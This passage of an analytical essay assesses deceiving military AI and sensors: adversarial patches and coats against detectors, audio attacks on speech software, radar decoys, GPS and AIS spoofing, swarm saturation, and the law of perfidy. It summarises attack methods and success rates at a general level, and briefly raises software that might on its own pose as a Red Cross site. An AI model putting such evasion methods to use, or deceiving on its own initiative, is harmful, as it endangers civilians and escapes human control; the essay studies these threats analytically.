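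All of these targets are public detectors, and a military model trained on secret images may differ from an attacker's stand-in more than these detectors differ from each other. However, armed forces sometimes build on public models, as TNO did in its camouflage experiments, which gives an attacker a better starting point. RAND's argument about knowledge is sound if the attacker needs a dependable result against an unknown model, but weak if success half the time is enough.

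### Height and distance

In RAND's outdoor test, Zhang and colleagues used a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler, with and without printed patches, in a remote area of high desert and foliage. The drone flew at heights of up to 400 feet. They ran three detectors on the footage, each trained on a different set of overhead images, and gave the attacker full knowledge of all three. When the team pasted the patches into digital images, detection fell almost to zero. In the drone footage, the patches did not hide the jeep even at about 100 feet, where they made the detectors mark it as two separate objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared.

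The detectors were poorly suited to the scene. Two were trained on pictures of towns, and one of these often labelled the jeep as a building even without a patch. The test is therefore better evidence of whether patches stop a detector from drawing a box than of whether they would make a good vehicle detector miss its target.

From this result the team inferred that an attacker facing a high-flying aircraft might need patches the size of football fields, which assumes that the aircraft carries the same camera as the drone. The number of pixels across a patch is roughly *fw*/*d*, where *w* is its width, *d* the distance and *f* a number that grows with the magnification of the lens. Surveillance aircraft carry long lenses so that a distant vehicle still fills enough pixels to recognise, and a patch that covers a third of the roof at 100 feet still covers a third of it at 25,000 feet. Distance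 therefore helps the searcher only if the detector can recognise the vehicle from fewer pixels than the pattern needs to work. RAND's detectors could, presumably because an outline survives blurring better than fine detail does, but this advantage is much smaller than the football-field estimate implies.

Attackers can also design patterns for small images. Yan and colleagues found that training their clothing pattern at several sizes raised its success in simulation from 59% to 93%. The car patches that Du and colleagues tested worked at heights above RAND's 100 feet. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), which reproduces that team's physical results, gives the filming heights as about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). The roof patches were about 1.2 metres long.

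The patches lowered the detector's average score for a car by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the light and the placement. If a car scores 0.95 without a patch and the software shows anything above 0.5, an 80% reduction would bring the score down to 0.19 and hide the car, but a 25% reduction would leave it at 0.71, and the software would still show it. Strips laid on the ground around a car worked better than roof patches in digital tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car, whereas strips depend on exact placement. The outdoor result is a reason for caution about *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which proposed hiding targets by patterning only their surroundings.

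Several later vehicle studies used scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests on 1:24 model cars. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 model defeated 66% to 73% of detection attempts, depending on the family of detector. The rate was lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used an 18-centimetre printed car in front of projected aerial photographs, with too few pictures taken to calculate the usual accuracy score. These tests show that a pattern can survive printing and photography, but they leave out haze, vibration, video compression and mud.

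The infrared studies used real people, but at close range. In the main trial by Zhu and colleagues, eight volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. YOLOv9 missed the wearer of the computed coat in 80% of indoor pictures and 77% of outdoor ones, compared with 7% and 8% for an ordinary coat. The success rate fell by about 20 percentage points when wearers crossed their arms over the pattern, and it dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 8 metres in 0.4 seconds, so if it carried a similar camera, the coat would start to work only at the very end of an attack. The patches that Chen and colleagues tested also worked at 2 to 8 metres. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), a study of wearable cold patches, used a camera on a tripod.

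Yan's team filmed a subject in a printed shirt and trousers from a drone and reported that the clothing still worked as the distance changed. They did not give the drone's height. In their simulations, the camera was only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the pattern suits a low, slanting view better than an overhead one.

The two teams' success rates are also not directly comparable because they used different thresholds. Zhu's team counted a person as hidden when the detector's score fell below 0.7, while Chen's team required a score below 0.3, which is much harder for an attacker to achieve.

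### Cheaper ways to hide

RAND's case for simpler methods rests mainly on its audio experiment. An army that intercepts radio traffic can use software to recognise who is speaking, and the speakers would like to prevent that. Zhang and colleagues altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers in four ways and measured how often the software still identified the speaker:

| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
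|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recorder measures the sound. Cutting it by only 10% greatly reduced accuracy, though human listeners noticed no difference. An enemy could make this change with an ordinary audio editor, and it would have been far more effective than an attack that requires expertise in machine learning.

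The comparison understates how well the computed attack works, however, because its inventors designed it to fool software that transcribes speech, and RAND tried it on software that identifies speakers. It succeeded every time against transcription software. In one demonstration, software transcribed a doctored recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", while people heard the original words. The team also sent clips over a real radio, but static ruined the transcription of altered and unaltered clips alike, so the trial could not show whether the attack works over radio. They considered the threat to speech software more serious than the threat to cameras. A newer method needed no copy of the model and had succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests in which the sound travelled through the air, though these took place in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the speaker.

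For radar, the team tested a metal corner reflector, a simple object that reflects strongly. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path, and a reflector one foot wide appears in it as a very bright spot. In simulation, the team added such spots to radar images containing ten types of military vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 when a reflector sat at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After retraining on images with centred reflectors, the detector scored 56.

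This experiment is weak evidence about computed patterns, because the reflectors mostly worked by covering the vehicle with glare. The team did compute the best positions for three reflectors on a few images, and found that they worked best clustered around a single vehicle. The recovery after retraining is also a narrow result, because the retrained detector was tested with the same reflector in the same place. When Zhu's team trained YOLOv9 on their own computed patterns, the coat's success in simulation fell only from 86% to 75%. Retraining also cannot start until someone notices the problem, which, as RAND acknowledged, is difficult when the purpose of the attack is to prevent detection.

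Experiments that also test an arbitrary pattern show most clearly what the computation adds. In the digital tests by Woo and Lee, the car detector's mean average precision was 56 without patches, 20 with a random patch on each roof and 6 with a computed one. The random patch alone lowered the score by 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed one. An army with no access to any model could therefore have got most of the benefit by putting a busy pattern on each roof, which supports RAND's position.

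Computing the layout of the insulating squares did help the infrared coat. The coat hid its wearer in 80% of indoor pictures, against 27% for a coat with the same number of squares in random positions. The materials were identical and the computation took about six hours, so the better coat would cost hardly any more to make. It also looks ordinary to the eye, unlike the striped trucks.

### One frame in a hundred

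RAND's remaining argument is about video. If a patch fools the detector in 99% of frames, then at 30 frames a second the software still detects the vehicle in 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 frames a second on average, or once every 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues thought a clever program could follow the vehicle with detections that frequent. If the frames are independent, the probability that the vehicle stays hidden for *T* seconds is 0.99 to the power 30*T*, which is about 5% for ten seconds and one in 70 million for a minute.

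The team stated in a note that it assumed the frames were independent, which is unrealistic. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle in the same light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If instead the patch works or fails for ten seconds at a time, the software misses the vehicle in all 300 frames of 99 spells out of 100 and detects it in all 300 frames of the remaining spell. The average is still one detection every 3.3 seconds, or 300 in 1,000 seconds. But the detections now come in bursts about 17 minutes apart on average, long enough for a truck to travel 11 kilometres at 40 kilometres an hour, and the chance of staying hidden for ten minutes is 55%.

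Physical tests give good reason to expect such long runs. One of Chen and colleagues' patches, designed for open country, hid people in 91% of frames against vegetation but only 31% among buildings. Someone wearing it who walked from a wood into a street would go from a long run of misses to a long run of detections. The team also built a panel of 24 electrically controlled elements that could change its pattern to suit the background. With the right pattern for each setting, the panel hid people in 82% of field frames and 56% of urban ones, which was worse than fixed patches designed for the same settings.

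RAND's 99% was also a generous assumption. At 80%, which is nearer to what the infrared coat achieved, the vehicle would be detected six times a second if frames were independent. Even with long runs of misses, a vehicle under continuous watch would not stay hidden for long. RAND's practical conclusion is therefore fairly reliable when a drone circles overhead, but much less so when a searcher depends on occasional still pictures, such as satellite images. With one picture per pass, a pattern that works 80% of the time hides the vehicle on four passes out of five.

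All of this concerns hiding. Zhang and colleagues left false alarms for later work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference, so their reassuring conclusion does not extend to decoys. Applied to decoys, their calculation favors the attacker, because a pattern that makes the software report a missile launcher in only 1% of frames would produce an alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. The defender could tell the software to ignore isolated detections, but RAND relied on those detections to expose the hidden vehicle. In RAND's scenario, analysts check every positive report, so each false alarm would take up their time.

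## Decoys and false signals

A decoy is an object or emitter, such as an inflatable missile launcher, that imitates a real target. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts, whereas jamming only drowns out the true one. A ship's crew soon notices jamming because the ship's position disappears or freezes. A spoofed receiver still works but shows the wrong position, as Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* explains.

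Deceivers often combine jamming and spoofing. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, says that strong noise usually hides the true satellites first, then the receiver searches for anything that resembles them and locks on to a false signal that is louder than the noise. News reports and tracking companies often call the combination "jamming", so their jamming figures usually include spoofing.

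A good decoy imitates the shape, heat or echo of a real target, such as a missile launcher. The sensor reports that signal correctly, so a model that labels it "launcher" gives the best answer the data allow, and a human analyst would probably agree. An adversarial example instead exploits how the model weighs information. A computed patch on a truck's roof can make the model misidentify a photograph in which a person would still recognise the truck. Because a decoy does not rely on such errors, the deceiver needs no copy of the model, and the same decoy can fool any model or analyst relying on the same sensor. Retraining helps the searcher only if the data contain some difference between the decoy and the real thing.

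### Imitating a signature

An object's signature is the pattern it leaves in a sensor's data, and its visible shape is often the easiest part to copy. UNITED24 Media's *How this 100-year-old war trick is outsmarting Russian drones in Ukraine* describes inflatable copies of Soviet-era equipment made by a designer, Talanov. He says that even an operator who correctly suspects a decoy loses time deciding, though as their maker he has an interest in saying so.

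Faking heat takes more effort. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces lit fires under wrecked tanks to make them appear warm to infrared sensors, according to an article on decoys in War on the Rocks. The wrecks already had a tank's shape and metal, and the fires added the missing heat. Sound can also act as a decoy. Before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices, according to Ryan and Singer. The assault, carried out entirely by robots, then came from an unexpected direction.

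A radar decoy has to return an echo like that of the aircraft it imitates. Radar measures distance by timing echoes, and each part of an aircraft returns an echo at a slightly different moment. The echo from a fighter 15 metres long is spread over 100 billionths of a second (2 × 15 ÷ 300,000,000). The echo from a decoy three metres long is spread over only 20 billionths, so a radar with fine enough resolution could tell them apart by length alone.

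The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD), a small jet-powered missile, electronically imitates the longer radar echo of a larger aircraft. Work began in 1995 and the first test flight was in 1999, according to DARPA's *Miniature Air-Launched Decoy*. The electronics are classified, but BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* explains the principle from a Boeing patent. The decoy receives the radar's pulse, splits it and sends the parts back with different delays, which makes the source seem longer. It adds the flicker that a jet engine's spinning blades give to an echo. It also varies the strength and polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves), because the point on a large aircraft that reflects most strongly shifts as the aircraft moves.

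MALD is a decoy that spoofs radar by sending false versions of the radar's own signal, and it succeeds when the radar tracks it. A later version, MALD-J, can also jam, which is meant to stop the radar from tracking the strike aircraft at all. American plans called for 3,000 missiles, 2,400 of them with the jammer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy (MALD)*. Raytheon restarted production in July 2026. SlashGear's *Updated US Decoy System Puts Non-Existent Fighter Jets On Enemy Radars* adds that the missiles have been used in the Russia-Ukraine war, but gives no results.

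Dolan proposes a dummy command post with working tracking equipment, because steady transmissions from one spot help an analyst recognise a headquarters. The dummy can also relay the real headquarters' messages, so genuine traffic comes from the false site and the real one can transmit at lower power. To fool cameras, it has worn-out tents, broken antennas and a mock generator warmed by a truck's exhaust. The crew operates the radios by wire from several hundred metres away.

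The imitation does not need to survive a long inspection. The drones of the training centre's opposing force stay over a site only long enough to confirm it, because they have other targets to check. But Dolan calls these methods "unexercised" and reports no trial in which a dummy drew fire. His article is good evidence of what an enemy looks for with its sensors, but not of how often a dummy would fool them.

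### Ten launchers and forty decoys

Suppose an army hides 10 real launchers among 40 decoys. The enemy's classifier flags 90% of the real launchers and 60% of the decoys, or 9 launchers and 24 decoys. Only 9 of the 33 flagged sites, or 27%, hold real launchers. An analyst who picked one of the 50 sites at random would find a real launcher 20% of the time.

If the classifier learns to flag only 10% of the decoys, it produces 9 correct flags and 4 false ones, so 69% are real. An enemy that fires one missile at every flagged site would use 13 missiles instead of 33 to attack the same nine launchers. The general rule is:

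real flags ÷ false flags = (launchers ÷ decoys) × (share of launchers flagged ÷ share of decoys flagged)

The first classifier gives 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 correct flags for each false one, and the improved classifier gives 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The deceiver can respond by building more decoys or better ones. Relying only on more decoys would be expensive, since it would take 240 to bring the share of the improved classifier's flags that are correct back down to 27%. If a decoy matched the launcher in everything the sensor records, the classifier would flag both equally often, and its flags would be no better than a random choice.

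The deceiver can also make the real launchers look like decoys. If the improved classifier then flags only half of them, it produces 5 correct flags and 4 false ones. That means 56% of its flags are still correct, but five launchers escape instead of one. Armed forces that judge a classifier only by the share of its flags that are correct could overlook this loss.

The calculation does not estimate how quickly the classifier would improve. The Pokrovsk veteran in War on the Rocks expects a new false signature to work for a short time, until the enemy has trained its software on confirmed examples. He calls this a hypothesis because outsiders cannot observe the output of military classifiers. To get confirmed examples, the enemy must establish which targets were false by inspecting the site after a strike or checking with another kind of sensor.

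Decoys also have to be worth their cost. The veteran puts high-end inflatable armoured vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000, which is reasonable if they attract a Javelin missile that cost the Pentagon about $217,000 in 2021. But Ukraine's drone commander puts a mass-produced attack drone at $400 without its explosive and specialised sensor. A ground decoy meant only to use up such drones would have to cost less than that, and the veteran found no documented example in use. Decoys are easier to justify in the air, where cheap decoy drones in mass raids draw expensive interceptors. An expensive ground decoy can still be worth buying if it saves a real launcher or keeps the enemy away from a planned advance.

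### Deception as reconnaissance

The veteran's false call for help at Pokrovsk in January 2025 cost nothing and did no damage, but the soldiers' reaction showed that the Russians held the trench. The two-minute delay before they reacted showed how quickly an intercepted message reached the Russian front line. The drone's camera also showed a third, unarmed person with the two soldiers, apparently a prisoner.

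Ryan and Singer list feedback among the maxims of deception that the US Army adopted from CIA research, because a deceiver needs to know whether the target believed the story. At Pokrovsk, the call was meant to provoke a reaction, and that reaction also served as the feedback. A deceiver might test a drone's software in the same way, by setting out a decoy and seeing whether the drone turns towards it. The result would be harder to interpret, because an observer cannot tell whether the software or a pilot chose the decoy.

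The veteran has proposed, but not shown, that the deception affects automated classifiers, and his decoy company, Fog Defence, would profit if armed forces accepted the idea. His account is good evidence that an inexpensive deception can reveal an enemy's position, but no evidence that the same deception works on a machine.

### False positions at sea

Much more public evidence exists about ships, because large vessels broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The position comes from the ship's satellite-navigation receiver, usually GPS, which compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites some 20,000 kilometres away. The signals are weak when they arrive, and civilian ones carry no proof of who sent them, so a stronger transmitter on the coast can imitate all the satellites at once. Todd Humphreys, a University of Texas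 engineer, explained in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* that AIS then passes the false position to every other ship in range. The same reports feed the software that tracks shipping worldwide.

In the best-known accident, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after spoofing shifted its displayed position on to a false straight track. It was stuck for more than five weeks. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) found the same false track in data from that January, at the same latitude to five decimal places of a degree, or about one metre.

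Raymaker and colleagues searched the position reports of more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025 for signs of spoofing. They used a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its earlier movement and corrects the prediction after each report. Their program marked a report as anomalous if it was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. A faulty transmitter can cause such errors on one ship, so the program then looked for several ships with anomalous reports in the same area at the same time. It found 31 such zones, and the team judged the evidence of spoofing strong in 22 of them, including 13 where outside reports supported it.

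One of the nine newly identified zones is less certain. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump due north, south, east or west, which Raymaker's team took as a sign of spoofing. The team found the same event in a separate American government feed, which makes a fault in one company's data unlikely. But the similar detector described in *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) would have discarded the event, because an error in transmitting one coordinate can produce such jumps.

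The war against Iran made the problem much larger. Windward, a maritime tracking company, counted more than 1,650 ships affected in the Gulf on 7 March 2026, a week after the first American strikes. The company called the interference jamming, but the ships appeared in false places, which noise alone would not cause. In May, about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, reporting speeds of nearly 50 knots, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026).

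Tracking software can easily reject a position that puts a tanker in the desert. Humphreys suspects that the circles are the default setting of cheap spoofing devices, so they may not be an attempt to fool trackers. The false tracks of 10 March were harder to reject. Schuler (2026) reported in *Electronic Fog of War* that they ran in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz and made ships that were anchored or elsewhere seem to be passing through it. The tracking platform MarineTraffic found the error by comparing the tracks with the ships' reported headings and with other movements at the time. The analytics firm Kpler added filters to remove false crossings and port calls.

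A slower deception could get past the tests that Raymaker's team used. If a false signal pulled a ship's reported position sideways at one knot, the error would grow by 31 metres a minute and reach 5 kilometres in under three hours. No single report would look implausible, and the filter would follow the false track because it updates its prediction after every report. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such interference, and treat their count as a minimum.

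Software that detects a false position may still be unable to recover the true one. Winkel's team followed ships in the Black Sea for three days in January 2026 as their reported positions jumped to circles near Novorossiysk. The true locations remained unclear. A tracker that deletes the false reports avoids showing ships in the wrong place, but it still loses them, much as it would under jamming. Many ships also stop transmitting on purpose. Of 296 vessels that Windward identified off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas on 21 April, only 74 were sending AIS signals, according to Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026).

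An automated alarm does not show who caused the interference either. Winkel's detector flagged suspicious jumps around Amsterdam every day, probably because of faulty data. In January 2026, a container ship off Los Angeles briefly reported a speed above 100 knots. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) report that the likely cause was a GPS test, which they found in the minutes of the local harbour safety committee.

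In these cases, commercial tracking services recorded false movements and analysts corrected them later. The cases do not show a military targeting system choosing the wrong ship. The two teams' detectors use hand-written rules rather than patterns learned from examples, but a learned system that took AIS reports as input would receive the same false positions.

### False identities

A ship can also broadcast false AIS data while its own receiver works correctly. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that probably did so, depending on how strictly they counted. The oil tanker *Hyperion* reported positions on land near Vladivostok while approaching port. People on the quay could see the ship, so the deception was aimed at distant trackers and regulators. Switching off AIS would also have hidden the ship from them, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as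 a warning sign.

In September 2026 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese survey ship of spoofing its location. The ship reported positions off south-east China and off Papua New Guinea on the same day, before it appeared near the northern Philippines, according to *Philippines accuses Chinese vessel of spoofing location in northern waters* (Lema, 2026). The ship could not have travelled that far in a day, which exposed the deception, but the coast guard learned where the ship was only by detecting it independently.

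Chinese boats have also broadcast false military identities. In September 2025 a fishing boat near Taiwan used the identity of a Russian warship, according to an Institute for the Study of War analysis summarised in Lokmat Times' *China uses fake ship signals to test Taiwan's defences* (2025). The institute thought the boats probably belonged to China's maritime militia and that one aim was to see how Taiwan would react. If so, the false identity served the same purpose as the radio call at Pokrovsk.

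Reuters found that a Chinese military drone had flown over the South China Sea at least 23 times under other aircraft's registration numbers, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. It usually appeared as a Belarusian cargo plane, and sometimes as a British Typhoon fighter or a North Korean airliner. On one flight it switched between several identities within 20 minutes. Experts doubted that this would fully deceive military radar, but thought it could cause a useful delay when targeting is highly automated. On 18 November 2025 the drone was using the Belarusian plane's identity just as the real plane left for Tehran. Software that relied on registration numbers would have placed the cargo plane in two locations at once, and could have attached the drone's record to the cargo plane and its crew.

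### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits most deception. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions calls lawful deceptions "ruses", and its examples include camouflage, decoys and misinformation. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust that the law protects someone, then betraying that trust. Showing a white flag and then shooting the soldiers who come forward is perfidy, but an inflatable launcher is a ruse because it leads nobody to expect legal protection.

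A false signal is harder to judge when only a machine detects it. *Ms. Dora Velenczei on perfidious warfare and AI systems* (Velenczei, 2025) discusses a scenario by the legal scholar William Boothby in which an autonomous weapon holds fire whenever it detects a white flag. An enemy displays one and then attacks. If a person were watching the weapon's video feed, the case would be fairly simple, because the flag would have deceived that person. Without an operator, it is unclear whether anyone has trusted the flag.

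Price (2020) holds that perfidy requires human confidence. In his example, an enemy sends malware to officials' pacemakers, which accept it as a genuine update from a civilian manufacturer. The enemy later makes the pacemakers fail. The officials die because their pacemakers accepted a false signal, but nobody believed that the law protected the sender. The wording of Article 37 supports this view, since it refers to leading an adversary "to believe" that he must give or will receive protection.

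White, Kwik and Velenczei take the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*. They argue that a machine in effect relies on a signal when it classifies an object as protected and therefore holds back a lawful attack. An army that programs a weapon to respect white flags has already decided to honour them, and the weapon carries out that decision. On this view, an enemy who deceives the weapon with a white flag betrays the army's trust even if no soldier sees the flag.

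Their test would not obviously cover Price's pacemakers, which check whether an update is genuine but make no decision about legal protection. It would cover a missile launcher carrying a pattern that a classifier reads as an ambulance but a person sees as random blotches, if the launcher's operators used that protection to kill. The functional view fits the purpose of the rule better, though it stretches the word "believe". Geoffrey Corn's *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) places the protection of civilians at the centre of the law that this rule supports. If false ambulances repeatedly fooled a weapon, its owners would have reason to make it stop sparing ambulances, and the wounded would suffer whether or not a human had believed the signal.

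The deceiver may also be a machine. In the Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?*, Kwik and Wiese warn of a theoretical risk that software defending a network might discover that posing as a Red Cross website stops attacks, and might do so before any person noticed. Perfidy requires an intent to betray, which would be hard to find in that case.

Disguising military objects as ordinary civilian ones also endangers civilians. If launchers disguised as delivery vans travel among far more real vans, most of the vans a classifier flags will be civilian, just as most alarms were false when 20 launchers stood among 10,000 trucks. These errors are worse than firing at an inflatable decoy, because a missile fired at a real van kills the driver. Article 37 may not forbid the disguise while a launcher only hides, because perfidy requires killing, injuring or capturing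 someone through the betrayal.

A lawful decoy can also draw fire towards civilians. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Gary Corn asks who is responsible when false signals persuade an enemy that forces are in a place where civilians live. The same problem arose in 1944, when the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy. The Oslo Manual, an expert restatement of the law, assigns responsibility to whoever takes control of an enemy weapon, according to how much control they have and for how long. Corn doubts that misleading the enemy's software amounts to control, and warns that treating it as control could excuse the deceived attacker from checking its targets.

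Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) proposes foreseeable harm as the test instead. If a deceiver can foresee that misleading the enemy's AI will send a strike into a village, the responsibilities of an attacker pass to the deceiver. This is a better guide than control, because someone who places a false signal can choose where it points without controlling the weapon. The test would also answer Corn's concern if the deceiver's duty were added to the attacker's instead of replacing it. The deceiver would then have to keep false targets away from homes, and the attacker would still have to check the target before firing.

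## Swarms and saturation

Saturation means presenting a defence with more objects or signals than it can process or engage. It can succeed without deception. If 150 armed drones approach a city whose defenders can shoot down 120, at least 30 get through, even if the defenders identify every one correctly. The Pokrovsk veteran in War on the Rocks points out that saturation uses up resources but does not lead the opponent to a specific false decision. Decoys can do both, because a defender who mistakes an unarmed drone for an armed one may fire an interceptor at it.

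Russia's ballistic missile attacks in July 2026 come close to pure saturation. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIX* counted 123 missiles, of which Ukraine intercepted only 28%. The rate was low because Ukraine was short of interceptors and Russia had made the missiles' final dive steeper, not because the missiles were misidentified.

In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another, so that if one fails, another takes over its target. News reports often use the word for any large raid. Suppose 100 drones attack 100 targets. If each drone picks a target at random, some will pick the same one, and about 37 targets will not be attacked. A coordinated swarm could assign one drone to each target.

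Most raids on Ukraine consist of many drones launched together. In February 2024, the Center for a New American Security described both sides' drones as mostly piloted by humans and not broadly networked (CNAS, 2024). *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (Euromaidan Press, 2025), which summarises an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, describes formations that follow a lead drone. Following a leader is a simple form of coordination, but it does not show that the drones divide targets among themselves.

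### The limits of a defence

A raid can overwhelm a defence by exceeding any one of several limits, the first of which is tracking capacity. A radar has to look at each object often enough to keep following it. If a look takes a hundredth of a second and every object needs one each second, the radar can follow at most 100 objects. Better software can schedule the looks more efficiently but cannot add radar time.

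Computing power limits how well the system matches new echoes to existing tracks. When ten drones fly close together, there are about 3.6 million ways to match ten echoes to ten tracks. Standard algorithms find the best match without trying them all, but when drones cross paths over several scans, the possible track histories multiply and the software has to approximate. Faster processors and better models help here, but they cannot recover details the radar did not record.

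AI helps most with the limits of analysts' attention. An analyst who spends 15 seconds on each of 200 tracks needs 50 minutes to review them all. In that time, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 150 kilometres. A classifier can sort the same tracks in seconds, but perhaps nobody will then check its output for mistakes.

A firing channel is the equipment and crew that one engagement occupies. In *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, Moskalenko (2026) describes how Ukraine's interceptor drones work. A radar team spots the incoming drone, and a crew launches an interceptor towards it. The operator then has to find the target through the interceptor's camera, close in from behind, and ram it or detonate the interceptor nearby. Cloud, fog and rain make the target much harder to find.

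Faster drones also tie up more firing channels, because each crew has time for fewer attempts. Suppose a crew covers a zone 60 kilometres deep and needs six minutes for each attempt. A propeller-driven drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes 18 minutes to cross the zone, which leaves time for three attempts. A jet-powered drone flying at 600 kilometres an hour crosses in six minutes, which leaves time for only one, even if the interceptor is fast enough to catch it.

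AI guidance could relieve this limit by letting one person supervise several interceptors, and it may also reduce misses. According to Kasapoğlu (2026), in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, interceptor drones succeeded against Shahed-type drones 70% of the time on average, while some AI-assisted units reported up to 95%. At the average rate, 100 kills would take about 143 interceptors, compared with about 105 at the higher rate. This comparison may overstate the benefit of AI, since the units using it may also have had better crews or easier targets.

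AI relieves shortages of interceptors less than it relieves other limits, because it can reduce waste but cannot manufacture missiles. A shortage in one part of the defence can also spread to another, so a $10,000 drone can weaken the defence against cruise missiles even if neither side mistakes it for one. Ukrainian fighter jets have destroyed well over 2,500 Geran attack drones (the Russian name for the Shahed) and Gerbera decoys, according to Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026). F-16 pilots save missiles by using cannon and cheaper rockets, but each flight still adds wear to the aircraft. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute therefore wants to save the fighters for cruise missiles and other threats that cheaper systems struggle to stop.

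### Gerbera and Parodiya

Russia began sending decoy drones with its Shaheds in late July 2024, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The Gerbera is made of foam and the Parodiya of wood, and War on the Rocks puts their price below $10,000. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which gives a small drone a much stronger radar echo. The lens is a layered ball that focuses radar waves on a reflector and sends them back toward their source.

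Sources disagree about what that echo resembles. The Pokrovsk veteran says it is similar enough to an armed Shahed's that defenders treat the decoy as a threat. Texty, as Euromaidan Press reported, says it can suggest something as large as an Il-76 transport plane. The difference matters for classification because a transport-sized echo moving as slowly as a Shahed would be an obvious sign of a decoy. Neither account gives radar measurements. Texty also reported that gun crews sometimes fired 30 to 40 programmable shells at a single drone without success. At $9,000 each, those shells cost $270,000 to $360,000.

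The decoys' share of launches appears to have fallen:

| Period | Drones launched | Share that were decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | not given | perhaps half |
| October to December 2025 | 15,876 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 35% |
| October 2026 | more than 8,740 | at most about 26% |

The 2024 figure is a Wall Street Journal estimate reported by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. The 2025 figures come from *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), which uses the official counts of armed drones that Ukraine began publishing in September 2025. For each earlier month of that year, Anokhin assumed that 59% of the drones were armed, so the table cannot be used to tell whether the share changed before September. The April count is from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.

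The October 2026 figure is calculated from two official counts. An air force spokesman reported a total of more than 4,000 jet-powered and 4,740 propeller-driven drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. Ukraine's General Staff counted 6,473 Shahed-type attack drones, according to UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The remaining drones, about a quarter of the total, were of other types, and some of them were armed. The two counts seem comparable. The General Staff's interception rates of 89% for ordinary Shaheds and 66% for jets give its overall rate of 75% only if about 3,900 of the 6,473 were jets, which is close to the air force's number.

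Jet-powered drones may explain much of the decline. Early in 2026 Russia often sent 600 to 1,000 drones in one raid, but by August it usually sent 150 to 300, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment reported by UNIAN. The institute thought the faster drones could now help saturate the defence. However, Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* reported that Russia still planned to build 50,000 decoys in 2026, alongside 60,000 long-range attack drones.

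Decoys are no longer reliably unarmed. Anokhin notes that some carry small explosive charges, and Ukrainian military intelligence has examined an enlarged Gerbera-2 with a 25-kilogram warhead. A defender might therefore be unsure whether to shoot at a Gerbera even after a classifier has correctly identified it.

### The interceptor calculation

Suppose Russia sends 200 objects, half of them armed, against a defence that can make exactly 120 kills. If the defenders cannot tell the objects apart, they destroy 60% of each kind, and 40 armed drones get through on average. Chance would rarely move that result outside a range of 33 to 47. With perfect discrimination, the defenders destroy all 100 armed drones and have 20 kills to spare. The average without discrimination is:

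armed drones that get through = armed drones × (1 − kills ÷ objects)

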